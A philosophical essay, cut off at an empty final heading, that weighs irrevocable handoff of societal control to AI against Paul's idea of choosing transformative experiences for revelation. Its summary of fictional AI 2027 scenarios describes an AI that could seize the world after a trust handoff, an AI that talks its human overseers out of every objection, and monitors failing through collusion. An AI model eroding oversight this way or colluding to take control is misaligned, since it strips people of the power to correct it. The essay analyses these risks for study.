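# Choosing for revelation and the option value lost by irreversible delegation to AI

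## What would it mean to hand control to AI for good?

A society delegates control to AI when it lets AI systems make the decisions that steer it, whether the law gives them that role or people stop deciding for themselves. The delegation is irrevocable if people could not undo it later. Irrevocable delegation raises the older problem of how to choose when people can learn what an option is like only by taking it, and may be unable to go back. The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that a person facing a life she cannot imagine may rationally choose it in order to find out what it is like. Economists who study irreversible choices put a value on being able to decide later with better information. When the unknown life is life under AI rule, Paul's argument offers a reason to delegate, while the economists' offers a reason to wait.

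Suppose a country's parliament is considering whether to let AI systems set the budget, adopt laws and run foreign policy. The systems have done well at smaller jobs, but no people has ever lived under such a government, so nobody can say what that is like. The step may also be permanent. Should the wish to find out what it is like count in favour of taking the step, and if so, how much?

Some writers now argue for handing control to AI. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), Matthew Adelstein, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, thinks that well-tested AI systems without hidden aims could decide better than people do. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* makes a more reluctant case, in which full deference to AI is probably the best strategy left if time runs short, and the hope is to keep people in charge of long-run questions about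 values.

### Trust handoff and decision handoff

"Handing over control" can mean two things, and either can happen without the other. *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a rough draft that Daniel Kokotajlo posted for comment in March 2026, distinguishes them. In a trust handoff, people put AI systems in a position to do them serious harm and rely on the systems not to. In a decision handoff, AI systems make the decisions, either with no human involved or with a human who formally approves each one but in practice accepts whatever the AI recommends. Kokotajlo takes his large-scale examples from *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast he co-wrote in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years.

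Small versions of both handoffs are already common. A programmer who lets Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write most of a codebase has made a trust handoff, because the model could have planted security holes that the programmer would never notice. A programmer makes a decision handoff by "vibe-coding", which means giving the model a general goal and accepting each suggestion unless it is plainly absurd.

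In the story, the large trust handoff comes in September 2027. Thousands of copies of the AI Agent-4 run in the data centres of a fictional company, OpenBrain. They help with the company's network security and advise its leaders, and now they have the job of designing and aligning their successor. Agent-4 looks obedient, but if it is not, it and its descendants could plausibly end up controlling the world.

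Kokotajlo's example of the large decision handoff is set in July 2028, in a branch of the story that goes better. A population of superintelligent systems called Safer-4 obeys a human Oversight Committee, so in some sense people are still in control. Yet Safer-4 negotiates and carries out a treaty with its Chinese counterpart on its own, and the committee doesn't object. Each time the committee objected in the past, Safer-4 patiently explained why the objection was wrong, and the committee was persuaded. Kokotajlo compares this to a child king with a trusted vizier. The king's word is still law, but an outsider who wants to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the vizier's mind and mostly ignore the king's.

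Delegation, as defined above, is a decision handoff of this largest kind. Kokotajlo finds it hard to imagine one without a trust handoff, because it would require controls good enough to stop AI systems from seizing power even while they made all the important decisions. A trust handoff without a decision handoff is easy to imagine, since people can depend on AI systems not to turn on them while still making the big decisions themselves. They may have good reason to stop there. A nonprofit's board might find a candidate for chief executive who would never lie to it or resist dismissal, and still decline to hire her because her values or appetite for risk differ from its own.

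People could permanently lose control to AI while they still appear to hold it. In the branch of *AI 2027* where AI systems take over the world, Kokotajlo puts the point of no return at the trust handoff. For months afterwards, chief executives and politicians keep arguing and issuing orders, and the AI systems keep obeying them. A parliament could therefore be debating whether to delegate control to AI when the delegation is already irreversible.

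Kokotajlo says that both kinds of handoff are matters of degree and that he treats them as yes-or-no events only for ease of communication. Onni, a commenter on the post, thought this simplification did real damage. Kokotajlo hopes that people might avoid ever handing off trust by having AI systems watch one another, but his range of trust handoffs includes, at one end, a system of diverse AI models that monitor one another and could fail only if all of them colluded. It is therefore unclear whether such a system avoids a trust handoff or is one. Onni pointed out that a company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, and that a country's workers could together expropriate its shareholders, yet it seems odd to say that the shareholders have "handed off trust". Without a clear line between what counts as a trust handoff and what doesn't, nobody can show that a prediction of one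 by a given date was wrong. Onni would rather measure how much oversight there is, how good the checks and balances are, and how far power sits with a single AI. Kokotajlo liked the comparison and said it left him somewhat dissatisfied with his own terms, though he denied that they were unfalsifiable.

The objection is a bigger problem for trust handoff than for decision handoff. People could check for decision handoff with the vizier test, a rough test based on whose thinking best predicts what the government will do. Trust handoff is harder to check because it depends on what AI systems could do if they tried, and by the time they try, it is too late to measure that.

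Onni also doubted that anyone would ever make a decision that clearly felt like handing off trust. If so, there may be no moment at which to consider whether to do it. Bentham's Bulldog expects such moments even in a slow handoff, because somebody would still have to give AI systems control of the legal system even if they spread gradually through business and culture. That is plausible when control is delegated by law. But a committee that gradually stops objecting never votes on the handoff, and real cases are likely to be less clear than the example of the country that debates the decision in parliament.

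### When is a step permanent?

"For good" means irreversibly. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) takes its definition of irreversible change from Verbruggen: the effects last long, revoking the change is impossible or extremely costly, and the change creates, destroys or impairs something that has no functional equivalent. Because it is very hard to be sure that a change is irreversible in theory, the paper uses the term "practically irreversible" for change that no motivated group could reverse with the will, knowledge and resources it has at the time. Electricity is one of its examples, because an attempt to get rid of it now would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life. Nuclear weapons are another, because they changed what great powers can gain or lose by fighting, and the knowledge of how to make them will not disappear.

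Delegation to AI could become permanent in three ways, and they do not all fit this definition equally well.

**The law bars reversal.** The country's constitution might give AI systems their powers and leave no procedure for taking them back. Some people might want that. Forethought, a research group that interviewed Adelstein, lists among the topics whether people should keep the ability to take back control or "tie ourselves to the mast". Kokotajlo imagines the United States and China using AI systems to enforce a promise to respect each other's sovereignty permanently, on the theory that suitably trained AI systems would keep promises that people would break. An unenforced legal bar is fairly weak. Parliaments repeal laws and revolutions discard constitutions, so a motivated group might well take the powers back. The bar becomes practically irreversible once its enforcers are too strong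 for people to defeat, though the obstacle is then their strength more than the law.

**Reversal is physically impossible.** AI systems might hold the weapons and the networks and refuse to give them up. Even if the systems were not hostile, hospitals and food supply might come to depend on them as completely as they now depend on electricity. Switching them off might then be technically possible but kill so many people that no group could go through with it. People might also lose the skill of governing. The 2026 post *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that a return of decision-making from AI systems to people is likely enough that societies should maintain their human institutions. A commenter replied that institutions can formally survive after losing the competence to take over.

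**Reversal is possible, but nobody ever chooses it.** The child king can dismiss his vizier at any time, and the Oversight Committee can overrule Safer-4, but neither does. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone cite the QWERTY keyboard as a case of lock-in, and it is a milder example of this, since few people think it is the best layout but almost everyone still uses it. On a natural reading of their definition, this kind of delegation is revocable rather than practically irreversible, because people have a working way to take control back and a motivated group would succeed if one ever formed. But a historian looking at the record two centuries later might be unable to tell it from irrevocable delegation.

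This last possibility is awkward because it covers both a success and a disaster. People may never take control back because AI rule is good and they can see that it is, or because the AI systems can talk them out of any objection, sound or unsound. Either way, the members of the Oversight Committee would have the same experience of raising a worry and then coming to agree that they had been mistaken.

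### What the parliament would need to know

The usual way to weigh a risky step is by its expected value. Multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* illustrates this with a $100 bet on the Kansas City Chiefs, who have a 50% chance of winning the Super Bowl. A win brings $105 and a loss costs $100, so the expected value is

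0.5 × 105 + 0.5 × (−100) = 2.5.

Not betting is worth 0, and someone who maximises expected value therefore bets.

The same arithmetic works for the country. Let 0 stand for carrying on under human government. Suppose that AI rule, if it turns out well, is worth 100, and that if it turns out badly it is worth −120, with even chances of each:

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−120) = −10.

The parliament should decline, but only by a small margin. If the chance of a good outcome were 55% instead of 50%, the sum would be +1 and the parliament should accept. These numbers are invented and don't support any conclusions about real AI systems. Each outcome's value covers the whole future, so the −120 is the value of bad AI rule that nobody ever ends. If people could get out after ten years, the loss would presumably be smaller and the sum would change.

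Maximin, a more cautious rule than expected value, picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It rules out the football bet, and it would keep the country under human government even if delegation had a 99% chance of success, because −120 is worse than 0. Caution has some merit when a society can delegate only once, whereas a gambler can make many small bets and expect the losses to even out. Maximin does not require probabilities, but like expected value, it requires knowing how good or bad the outcomes are, since otherwise nobody can tell which is worst.

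Paul challenges this input. On the definition in *At the Still Point of the Turning World* (Paul 2022), a transformative experience changes a person in two ways. It is epistemically transformative, because she learns from it what only living through it could teach her, and personally transformative, because it alters her deepest concerns or her sense of who she is.

Having a first child is the standard example. Friends can tell a prospective parent that it will be exhausting and wonderful, and she can reasonably believe them. The epistemic part, on Paul's account, is that she still does not know *how* it will be exhausting and wonderful, so she cannot judge what it will mean to her. Having the child then changes her priorities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a small example, a person who cared little about sleep until there was an infant to feed several times a night. The personal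 part consists of the larger changes to her life goals and core preferences.

Each part creates a different problem for the country's calculation. If life under AI rule is epistemically transformative, the parliament has no good way to arrive at 100 or −120. If it is personally transformative, it is unclear whose values even correct figures reflect, since the citizens who vote and the citizens who later live with the result may value the same life differently. Philosophers dispute how serious the first problem is, and several point out that a chooser can learn a good deal about what an experience is worth from other people's reports. A prospective parent can consult millions of parents, but the country cannot consult anyone who has lived under AI rule.

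AI rule might not be a transformative experience for everybody. A farmer under the child king may never notice that the vizier is running things, and a treaty that Safer-4 negotiates could leave most people's daily lives unchanged. Delegation seems more likely to transform people if it changes their work, their politics, or their sense of being responsible for how things go. Nobody knows how far those changes would go, so the parliament cannot look that up either.

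*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) applies Paul's idea to groups as well as individuals, and describes a danger in asking AI for help with such choices. A model can rank a person's or community's options and give each a probability or score. The score can then make a future look settled when its value depends on changes that only living through it would bring about. The same caution applies to the −10. It helps show how the considerations fit together, but it would be a poor reason to vote either way.

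Paul also writes that some choices seem reversible but are "effectively irreversible", because a person can undo the action but not what the experience did to her. Someone who emigrates to a very different culture can move back, but living there will have changed her somewhat. If the country took back control from its AI systems after twenty years, AI rule would have shaped its people, and they might want different things from government than the parliament that first voted did.

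## What is choosing for revelation?

The doubt about figures such as 100 and −120 comes from an argument about people choosing for themselves. *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting* (Paul 2015) describes someone who can have and afford a first child and has to decide whether she wants one. As guides for prospective parents recommend, she pictures her life in five or ten years, with a child and without one, and picks the life that looks better to her. Paul thinks that nobody can choose rationally on this basis. A woman who stays childless because she "knows" she would hate being a parent makes the same mistake as one who has a child because she "knows" she would love it.

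### Why nobody can finish the sum

The argument has four steps.

1. A person chooses rationally if she takes the option with the highest expected value. Rough estimates will do.
2. When the choice is about her own life, she judges an outcome largely by what living it would be like for her. This is its subjective value. It takes in the beliefs, desires and emotions she would have, as well as pleasure and pain.
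3. If the outcome is transformative, she can't know what living it is like until she lives it.
4. She therefore has no subjective value to put into the sum, not even a rough one, and she can't finish it.

Paul supports the claim about experience with a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She has learned everything that science can teach about colour, but when she walks out and sees something red, she learns what red looks like. Jackson was interested in whether physics leaves anything out. Paul needs only the simpler point that Mary could not have known beforehand what red looks like. She also couldn't have known whether red would delight or frighten her, or how strongly. She might have guessed right, but she would have had no grounds for the guess. On Paul's account, a childless person knows as little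 about what having a child is like as Mary knows about seeing red before she leaves the room.

After hearing Paul (2014) give *The Transformative Experience*, a talk to scientists that the website Edge published, Hugo Mercier raised the point that this may look like the ordinary uncertainty that decision theory handles all the time. Paul replied that in the standard case people know what the prizes are worth but are unsure of the odds, whereas in hers they might know the odds perfectly and still not know what the prizes are worth. She conceded that a chooser can get round this by listing every value the outcome might have and spreading her probabilities over the whole list, but the uncertainty is then enormous and the decision "becomes horrible in a different sense". The concession is significant because it lets people write down a calculation that they otherwise couldn't, though they have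 too little evidence to fill it in.

The philosopher Krister Bykvist pursues this point in his 2015 review of *Transformative Experience*, the book in which Paul made her full case. If an experience has subjective value because the person will care about it, then she needs evidence about how she will respond, which she can get without knowing what the experience is like. A prospective parent, for example, needs to know how likely she is to enjoy being a parent. Bykvist also notes that Paul allows, late in the book, that only some features of an experience may affect its value. Many childless people already know about lost sleep and devotion to somebody vulnerable. He seems right that this makes the prospective parent's calculation difficult rather than impossible. But his reply depends on evidence about how people respond, and there is hardly any for AI rule.

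Maximin doesn't avoid the problem, because it needs values too. Paul imagines a diner in the American Midwest who plays safe and orders the steak because she has eaten bad seafood before and knows how bad it can be. If someone offers her Vegemite, the Australian yeast spread, for the first time, she doesn't know how bad the worst case is. Listing "Vegemite tastes disgusting" as an outcome doesn't help, because she doesn't know how disgusting. This hardly matters for breakfast, but the unknown value of having a first child could be large enough, in either direction, to outweigh everything else in the decision.

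### The durian and the vampire

In both of Paul's best-known examples, someone must choose without knowing what one option is like, but the stakes are very different. In the Edge talk, someone in Thailand is choosing between pineapple and durian for breakfast. She likes pineapple but has never tasted durian, a Southeast Asian fruit that some people call the king of fruits and others compare to "eating vanilla ice cream by a sewer". She can't choose the one whose taste she prefers, because she doesn't yet have a preference.

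She might decide that she values discovery, flip a coin, or try the durian "for the heck of it". When the stakes are low, Paul says, "that's just fine". *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (Paul 2019) explains that if an experience is minor or easy to undo, someone who dislikes it can move on, and someone who skips it hasn't missed much.

The vampire case comes from *Becoming a Vampire* (Paul 2014), the opening chapter of her book. One painless bite would turn you into a vampire permanently. You would be immortal and very strong, with senses that no human has, but you would have to stay out of the sun and drink blood, which can come from cows and chickens. All your friends, who had lives and interests like yours, have already done it. They tell you that they love it and would never go back even if they could, but they can't explain why to a human. You get only one chance to become a vampire.

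The friends' reports are less useful than they look, because the friends now have the preferences of vampires and are reporting how vampires like being vampires. In the précis, Paul adds that vampires have a reputation for manipulating people and that the bite may have distorted the friends' preferences.

Both choices are epistemically transformative, but only the bite is also personally transformative and permanent. In the Edge talk, Paul moved straight from the durian to the high-stakes cases, which she said are the ones that matter, and she didn't recommend trying those for the heck of it. Her book, published the same year, does recommend something related.

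### Do I want to find out?

Paul's solution keeps the rules of rational choice but changes the description of what the person is choosing. According to Bykvist's review, someone deciding whether to become a vampire should value *discovering what it is like to be a vampire*, instead of trying to value *what it is like to be a vampire*. They would ask whether they want to find out, rather than which life they would enjoy more.

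Revelatory value is the value of discovering what a life is like, whether that life turns out good or bad. A person can know how much she cares about such discoveries before she makes one, so she can weigh that value when she decides. *Choosing to be changed* (McQueen 2017) illustrates this with Julia, a doctor who has always lived in a small English town and is thinking of volunteering at a hospital in wartime Syria. She can't know what the work would be like or what it would do to her, but she does know whether she values new experiences and wants to learn how they would change her. If she does, on Paul's view she can rationally go.

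The words "whether good or bad" are essential to the proposal. If discovering vampire life were worth having only when vampire life was pleasant, a chooser would first have to know whether it was pleasant, which she can't know before becoming a vampire. Paul therefore says of revelation that "you choose it for its own sake". Revelatory value thus differs from the value of information, which lies in improving a later choice. A diner who tastes durian to decide whether to buy a crate of it wants information. If she tastes it only to know what it's like, she wants revelation. Someone who becomes a vampire can't use what she learns to decide later whether to be one, because the change is irreversible.

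Paul thinks that finding out a life is bad can still be valuable, because people learn who they are from how they respond to what happens to them. In a passage from her book that Rushton quotes in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, she says that even choices that lead to hardship "are not without revelation", because a person still discovers what it is like to live with the consequences and manage them. That is believable about many hard experiences. People sometimes say they are glad to know what a miserable year abroad was like. It is harder to believe about the worst experiences, and Paul doesn't claim that discovery is always worth the hardship. When a member of the Edge audience pushed her towards the example of death, she asked, "Is discovery always good?" and said there was no simple answer.

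McQueen distinguishes a strong and a weak version of the proposal to choose for revelation. In the strong version, wanting the revelation is the only rational ground for choosing a transformative experience. In the weak version, it is the only rational ground *if* the person is deciding by what the experience would be like for her, and she may have other reasons altogether. For example, a queen who needs an heir can rationally have a child for that reason. Paul's emphasis on lived experience can push readers towards the strong version, but McQueen concludes that she holds the weak one. Paul's later *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019) supports this reading. She agrees there that objective moral values have to play a part in these choices, and is concerned with cases where those values don't settle the matter and what it would be like to live each life still matters a good deal.

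### Saying no, and changing one's mind

Someone may decide that she doesn't want to find out, and Paul considers avoiding a revelation just as rational as choosing one. A person who turns Dracula down may even believe the friends who say she'd be happier as a vampire, but she prefers to keep her human life and the things she now cares about.

Paul uses this to defend people who don't want children against the charge that they can't see what is good for them. Even if they would be happier as parents, they can refuse because they want to go on being who they are. Earlier in the *Reply*, she takes a more general point from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, that people sometimes choose unhappiness to remain themselves. One example is the Savage in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, who claims the right to be unhappy.

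Refusal matters more when the experience will change what the chooser wants. In a passage Bykvist quotes, Paul calls the problem "doubly serious" in that case, because the person knows neither what the outcome will be like nor by what standards she will judge it afterwards. The Edge talk gives the example of a woman who likes her life and thinks of herself as someone who doesn't have children. All the research indicates that if she became a parent, she would think it the best way to live. If she aims only for the highest satisfaction, she should have the child, which means giving up the person she is for one whose preferences are easier to satisfy. Paul finds that conclusion troubling, and in the *Reply* she explains why later happiness can't settle the question. Even if everyone who has had a frontal lobotomy seemed content, that would be a poor reason to have one, because the operation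 itself produces the contentment.

Paul's solution for this case is to widen the question. The chooser asks whether she wants to discover what the new life is like and also whether, and how, her preferences will change. If she says yes, she accepts that she may come to want things she can't now foresee. Whether she says yes or no, she decides by a preference she has now, so she doesn't have to guess what her future self will prefer. This leaves open whether the person she becomes ought to have some say. Bykvist (2019), in *Paul’s Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, remarks that Paul says comparatively little about changing preferences. He also thinks that her solution suits tasting durian in safety much better than it suits high-stakes choices.

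### Do we want to find out what AI rule is like?

Paul briefly mentions AI in the *Reply*, where her example of a known unknown is an AI that could surpass anything a human can do. People know that they don't know what it would bring, how they should decide whether to build it, or how they would control it. She then returns to the choices of individuals. Applying her question to the parliament therefore extends her view, and some parts of the argument apply there better than others.

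A country considering AI rule would also not know what living under it is like, and it would have worse advice. Its most likely advisers would be AI systems, which might have their own reasons for recommending AI rule and, unlike the vampires, would have no experience of what they were recommending.

Citizens can also answer the reformulated question today: do we want to find out what it is like to live under AI rule? Some will be curious about a society that no longer has to argue over its budget. Others will care more about people continuing to govern themselves, and will say no. On Paul's view, they can say no even if they accept a forecast that everyone would be happier. Supporters of AI rule could not prove their case by pointing to how satisfied people would be afterwards, because AI rule might itself have caused that satisfaction. For example, the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* came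 to agree with Safer-4 every time, and would presumably have reported that it was satisfied.

The idea that carries over least well is that people should judge the outcome mainly by what it is like to live with it. That is natural for someone choosing her own breakfast or career. A parliament also has to consider whether people will survive, whether the laws will be fair and whether minorities will be safe, and it is deciding for millions of people who may not share its members' curiosity. On the weak version of Paul's proposal, revelation can count in such a decision alongside these considerations but can't replace them.

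The country's sum can show what this means. If Paul is right, the parliament has no business using 100 and −120 for how life under AI rule would feel. The two figures can still stand for what people can judge from outside, such as how many die in wars and how much everyone has to live on. Let R be the revelatory value of delegation, measured on the same scale. People would find out what AI rule is like whether it went well or badly, so R goes into both outcomes:

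0.5 × (100 + R) + 0.5 × (−120 + R) = −10 + R.

Delegation now has the higher expected value if R is more than 10. If R is 20, the good outcome is worth 120, the bad one −100, and the expected value is +10. The wish to discover has reversed the decision without making AI rule any safer, and the country would still face an even chance of losing 100. A parliament that followed maximin would refuse unless R were above 120, because the worst outcome of delegation would otherwise be no better than 0.

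Nobody knows how large R is. Paul doubts that units of pleasure can measure the value of what an experience reveals, though she doesn't say that this value can't be compared with others. R belongs in the bad outcome only if there are people left to discover something. Another century of human government would also teach people things they don't know now, so R should include only what delegation would reveal beyond that.

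The parliament also has more time than the person facing Dracula. He gives her only a few moments to decide and will never repeat the offer, so she gains nothing by waiting. The parliament can usually say no this year and vote again next year. In the Edge discussion, Paul suggested another way to choose when the outcomes are unknowable, which is to follow general principles. She gave the example of playing chess against a grandmaster, when she can't evaluate all the positions that moving her queen might lead to. For a parliament, an obvious principle to consider would be to avoid any irreversible step that it could just as well take later.

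## Can the wish to discover justify a high-stakes choice?

Few philosophers have accepted Paul's proposal. Daniel Villiger's 2024 survey of the debate, titled *Transformative Experience* like Paul's book, collects three objections. First, if the unknown value of living a life can outweigh everything a person knows about it, as Paul thinks, then it can outweigh the value of discovery too. Second, if discovery is valuable because of how it feels, nobody knows its value in advance, and if it is valuable for some other reason, it carries no more weight than the other things people already know. Third, if both options are new, both bring discoveries, so the wish to discover doesn't favour either.

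None of this matters much for durian. The trouble starts when the person could lose something.

### The unknown can outweigh discovery too

Paul argues that people can't choose an option based only on what they already know about it. A woman might want a child partly to pass on her DNA, and she can be fairly sure that having a child would do that. But being a parent might turn out so miserable, or so wonderful, that passing on her DNA hardly matters. The unknown subjective value might, in Paul's word, "swamp" the known values.

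Revelatory value is supposed to be something she knows about beforehand, so it seems just as exposed. Villiger's survey notes that nobody has given a reason for exempting it. The country's sum shows the difficulty. Let S be the subjective value of AI rule, meaning how much better or worse it would be to live under than human government. The expected value of delegation is then

−10 + R + S.

If R is 20, the total under Paul's reformulated question is +10, but only because that question leaves out S. If S were −200, including it would bring the total to −190.

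Kauppinen (2015), in *What's So Great About Experience?*, objects to basing a choice on one consideration while ignoring others that matter. Someone choosing a restaurant can't rationally ignore the prices and go by the food alone. Similarly, someone who becomes a vampire because she likes staying out all night and sleeping through the day has a reason of sorts, but she is ignoring immortality and the diet of blood. Kauppinen thinks her choice is rational only in a thin sense, which has no bearing on what she ought to do.

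Paul's defenders could answer that S cancels out. If people have no idea whether AI rule would be good or bad to live under, they might treat −200 and +200 as equally likely. S then averages zero and R decides the matter. But this depends on an exact balance for which nobody has evidence. Put the chance of −200 at 55% instead of 50%, and S averages

0.55 × (−200) + 0.45 × 200 = −20,

which takes the total from +10 to −10. The answer also proves too much. If unknown values cancel, they cancel for the woman who wants to pass on her DNA as well. She can then decide by what she knows, and she never needed to ask whether she wanted a revelation.

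Another way out is to deny that what an option is like matters enough to swamp anything. Reuter and Messerli, whose work Villiger (2023) examines in *Rational transformative decision-making*, give the example of a woman who bases 40% of her decision about having a child on whether her partner wants one, 35% on money, and 25% on what it would be like for her. She scores each option from 0 to 1 on each point. Her partner wants a child, and their finances are middling either way, so before she considers what it would be like, the scores are:

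- child: 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.575
- no child: 0.40 × 0 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175

Even if parenthood scores 0 on the last point and childlessness scores 1, childlessness reaches only 0.425, so she can choose parenthood without knowing what it is like.

Villiger replies that the result comes from the scoring. The model lets what parenthood is like count for at most 0.25, whereas Paul's worry is that nobody knows where the cap should be. A parliament would make the same mistake if it scored AI rule out of ten for "quality of life" and gave that score a quarter of the total weight. Reuter and Messerli also asked people to weight the considerations for and against having a child, and respondents gave what it would be like only 17% on average. But a replication by Chituc and colleagues, which Villiger cites, suggests that people gave it a low weight partly because they couldn't evaluate it.

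Kauppinen goes further and argues that people shouldn't base life choices mainly on experience. He thinks that an experience, simply as an experience, is good for someone only so far as it contributes to her happiness, and that many of the things that matter most in life, such as friendship and achievement, aren't experiences. He appeals to Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that could give someone a perfect illusion of the life of her dreams. She would be better off actually living that life, although it would feel the same. He concludes that life choices should be "story-regarding", meaning that the chooser asks whether an option would advance something worthwhile that builds on her past efforts and fits her commitments. When the painter Gauguin left his family for Tahiti, he presumably had no idea what living there would be like, but he could still know that becoming a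 great artist would be better for him than remaining a mediocre one.

Kauppinen adds that the unknown part is probably smaller than people fear. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert found that people regularly overestimate how much events will affect their feelings. People who lose a limb or fail to get tenure usually return to near their ordinary mood sooner than they expected. There are exceptions, such as living with an abusive spouse, but Kauppinen thinks people can tell in advance that those will be bad.

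Villiger accepts neither argument. He thinks that a couple who knew a family would make them massively unhappy would most likely not start one, however well it suited the story of their relationship. He also points out that knowing an outcome would be bad is different from knowing whether it is a −1 or a −100. Some people don't recover. One analysis of German survey data found a sustained fall in life satisfaction among 7.2% of new parents, and in a separate survey of 1,228 German parents, about a fifth said they regretted parenthood. Those who do recover may still have several bad years first.

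These figures show that what parenthood is like can matter a great deal. The same German analysis also found no long-term effect for 88.4% of parents, so a prospective parent who knows both percentages faces something close to an ordinary risk. Nobody has such figures for AI rule, so swamping is a more serious worry for the parliament than for the parent. It threatens R along with every other value the parliament thinks it knows.

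Villiger proposes finding out whether S is positive without trying to measure it. A person can rationally choose a transformative option that she wants if her past desires for such experiences have mostly led to good ones, if people who wanted this particular experience report that it was good, and if the option's known value is at least as high as the total value of any alternative. The third condition rules out burning an enemy's car, even if the revenge would be satisfying. The parliament would fail the second condition, because no one can report on the experience.

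A society might ask an AI system to predict how it would value life under AI rule, instead of handing over power to find out. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, considers a proposed tool that would use a patient's emails and social media posts to predict which treatment she would want. He argues that even this tool relies on generalisations from other people. It might detect how often she watches baby videos, but it needs data on other people who watch them to infer how she would value being a parent. No one has lived under AI rule, so the AI would have no such data and a confident prediction would be a guess.

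### Is finding out an experience?

Paul wants people to choose revelation for its own sake, which leaves open what is valuable about it. If the value lies in the experience of finding out, the prospective parent has to know what that experience will be like, and Bykvist doubts that she can. He reports that learning what Vegemite tastes like felt quite different from learning what being a parent is like. Paul herself allows that what an experience is like may depend on its content. If so, someone who doesn't know what she will discover doesn't know how discovering it will feel.

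If important discoveries are similar enough that someone can judge a new one from those she has already made, then she can also judge a new experience from those she has already had. Bykvist asks for an argument that a discovery is easier to evaluate than the thing discovered, and it is hard to see what that argument would be.

Paul has conceded part of this. *Transformative Experiences and How to Live Life to the Fullest* (Ulusoy, 2018), a master's thesis on the revelation proposal, reports that Paul later said she doesn't claim the proposal entirely succeeds, since what a transformative choice will reveal is uncertain. Paul also told Kauppinen in correspondence that she doesn't fully endorse the view that revelatory value is enough to justify a major life decision.

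The more natural reading is that people want to know. Someone who is curious about durian wants to know how it tastes, and she doesn't care how it feels to know. She may want to recommend it to friends, or to have them think her daring, or she may have no further reason. On this reading she can tell in advance how much she wants the knowledge, so the puzzle about the feel of discovery disappears. Bykvist prefers this reading, but it weakens Paul's position a good deal. Wanting to know becomes an ordinary value that a person has to weigh against health, money and morality. If those known values can't settle a transformative choice because the unknown might far outweigh them, wanting to know can't settle it either.

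Bykvist and Stefánsson, in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice* (2017), use this to argue that the proposal helps nobody who needs it. They imagine a "texture fetishist", for whom the value of an outcome depends very largely on the exact texture of the experience, over and above whether it is pleasant. In Bykvist's later version, a crystal ball tells this man how happy and how rich he would be as a parent, how his career would go, and how happy the child would be. He still can't say whether he should have the child, because he doesn't know what the experience would be like in texture.

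Bykvist and Stefánsson think that only the texture fetishist has Paul's problem. Most people, given everything in the crystal ball, would know enough to decide. But Paul's solution doesn't work for the texture fetishist, because he cares about a discovery only for its texture, which he doesn't know until he has made it. The solution does work for people who want knowledge for its own sake, but they already care about things they can evaluate in advance, so they could already decide. Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, also doubts that there was a special problem to solve. She thinks that people can know what most experiences are like before they have them, and that strictly epistemically transformative experiences are very rare.

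A defender of Paul could reply that ordinary people care a great deal about what their lives will be like, and could point to Villiger's couple, who would give up having a family to avoid massive unhappiness. The example doesn't quite meet the argument, because the crystal ball would reveal unhappiness. The couple lack only information that the crystal ball would supply, so they aren't texture fetishists.

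That seems to be the parliament's position too. Even if its members don't care exactly what life under AI rule would be like, they can worry that they can't tell whether people would be content or miserable. Bykvist and Stefánsson's argument explains this problem as a shortage of evidence rather than a new kind of obstacle to rational choice, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence. Wanting to know how AI rule would turn out is no substitute for evidence that it would turn out well.

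### What if both paths are new?

Ulusoy points out that every new experience teaches something, so someone who chooses only by her wish to discover should accept all of them. If she has to choose between durian and Vegemite, that wish gives her no basis for choosing. It also can't explain why she might rationally turn down the durian, although people who like new experiences often turn some down.

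But people are usually more curious about some things than others. A woman may badly want to know what it is like to raise a child and have no wish to know what it is like to fight in a war. Ulusoy allows that outside information might help people judge what a particular discovery would be worth to them. However, people usually learn more from such information than what the discovery is worth. If the woman is curious about parenthood because her friends describe a love unlike any other, she has also learned something about how parenthood tends to go. So as she becomes better able to rank discoveries, she has less need to decide by discovery alone.

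Ulusoy doesn't think outside information makes the proposal work when the experience will change the person's preferences. Someone can't use a general liking for discovery to decide which new self she should prefer to become. She also can't rely on that liking to last, since it is one of the preferences that might change.

Paul tends to describe refusal as keeping the life one has. Kauppinen replies that there is no such option. Someone who marries finds out what being married is like, and someone who doesn't marry finds out what it is like to remain unmarried, which at seventy is unlikely to resemble being unmarried at thirty. Since both choices bring a revelation, the wish for revelation can't be the reason to choose one over the other.

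The same is true of the parliament's choice. Suppose it votes against delegation, and ministers keep making the important decisions while very capable AI systems draft their bills, run the laboratories and answer any question citizens ask. No one has lived in that society either. Its citizens would find out whether voters with such advisers disagree less or only argue better, how people spend their time when they no longer need to do most of the work, and whether ministers can stay in charge of advisers who understand every issue better than they do. Living through this might change what people care about as thoroughly as AI rule would, so both options may be transformative, even though only delegation looks like a drastic change.

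This makes R smaller than it first looks. Suppose the discoveries of AI rule are worth 20 and those of human government with very capable AI are worth 15. Then R is 5, and the expected value of delegation, leaving S aside, is

−10 + (20 − 15) = −5.

A parliament would delegate if it counted only the first figure, but not if it counted both. If people would learn more by governing themselves with such tools than by delegating, R is negative, and curiosity is a reason to vote against delegation.

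It isn't obvious whether people would discover more under AI rule or human government. AI rule is further from anything people have lived through, which suggests they would learn more from it. But people also learn much by making decisions and living with the results, and AI rule would take the largest decisions away from them. A country that starts with human government can still delegate later and learn what both are like, an option it would lose by delegating irrevocably first. Even someone who cared only about discovery might therefore want to begin with human government, unless she was impatient to see AI rule in her own lifetime.

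### What can discovery still decide?

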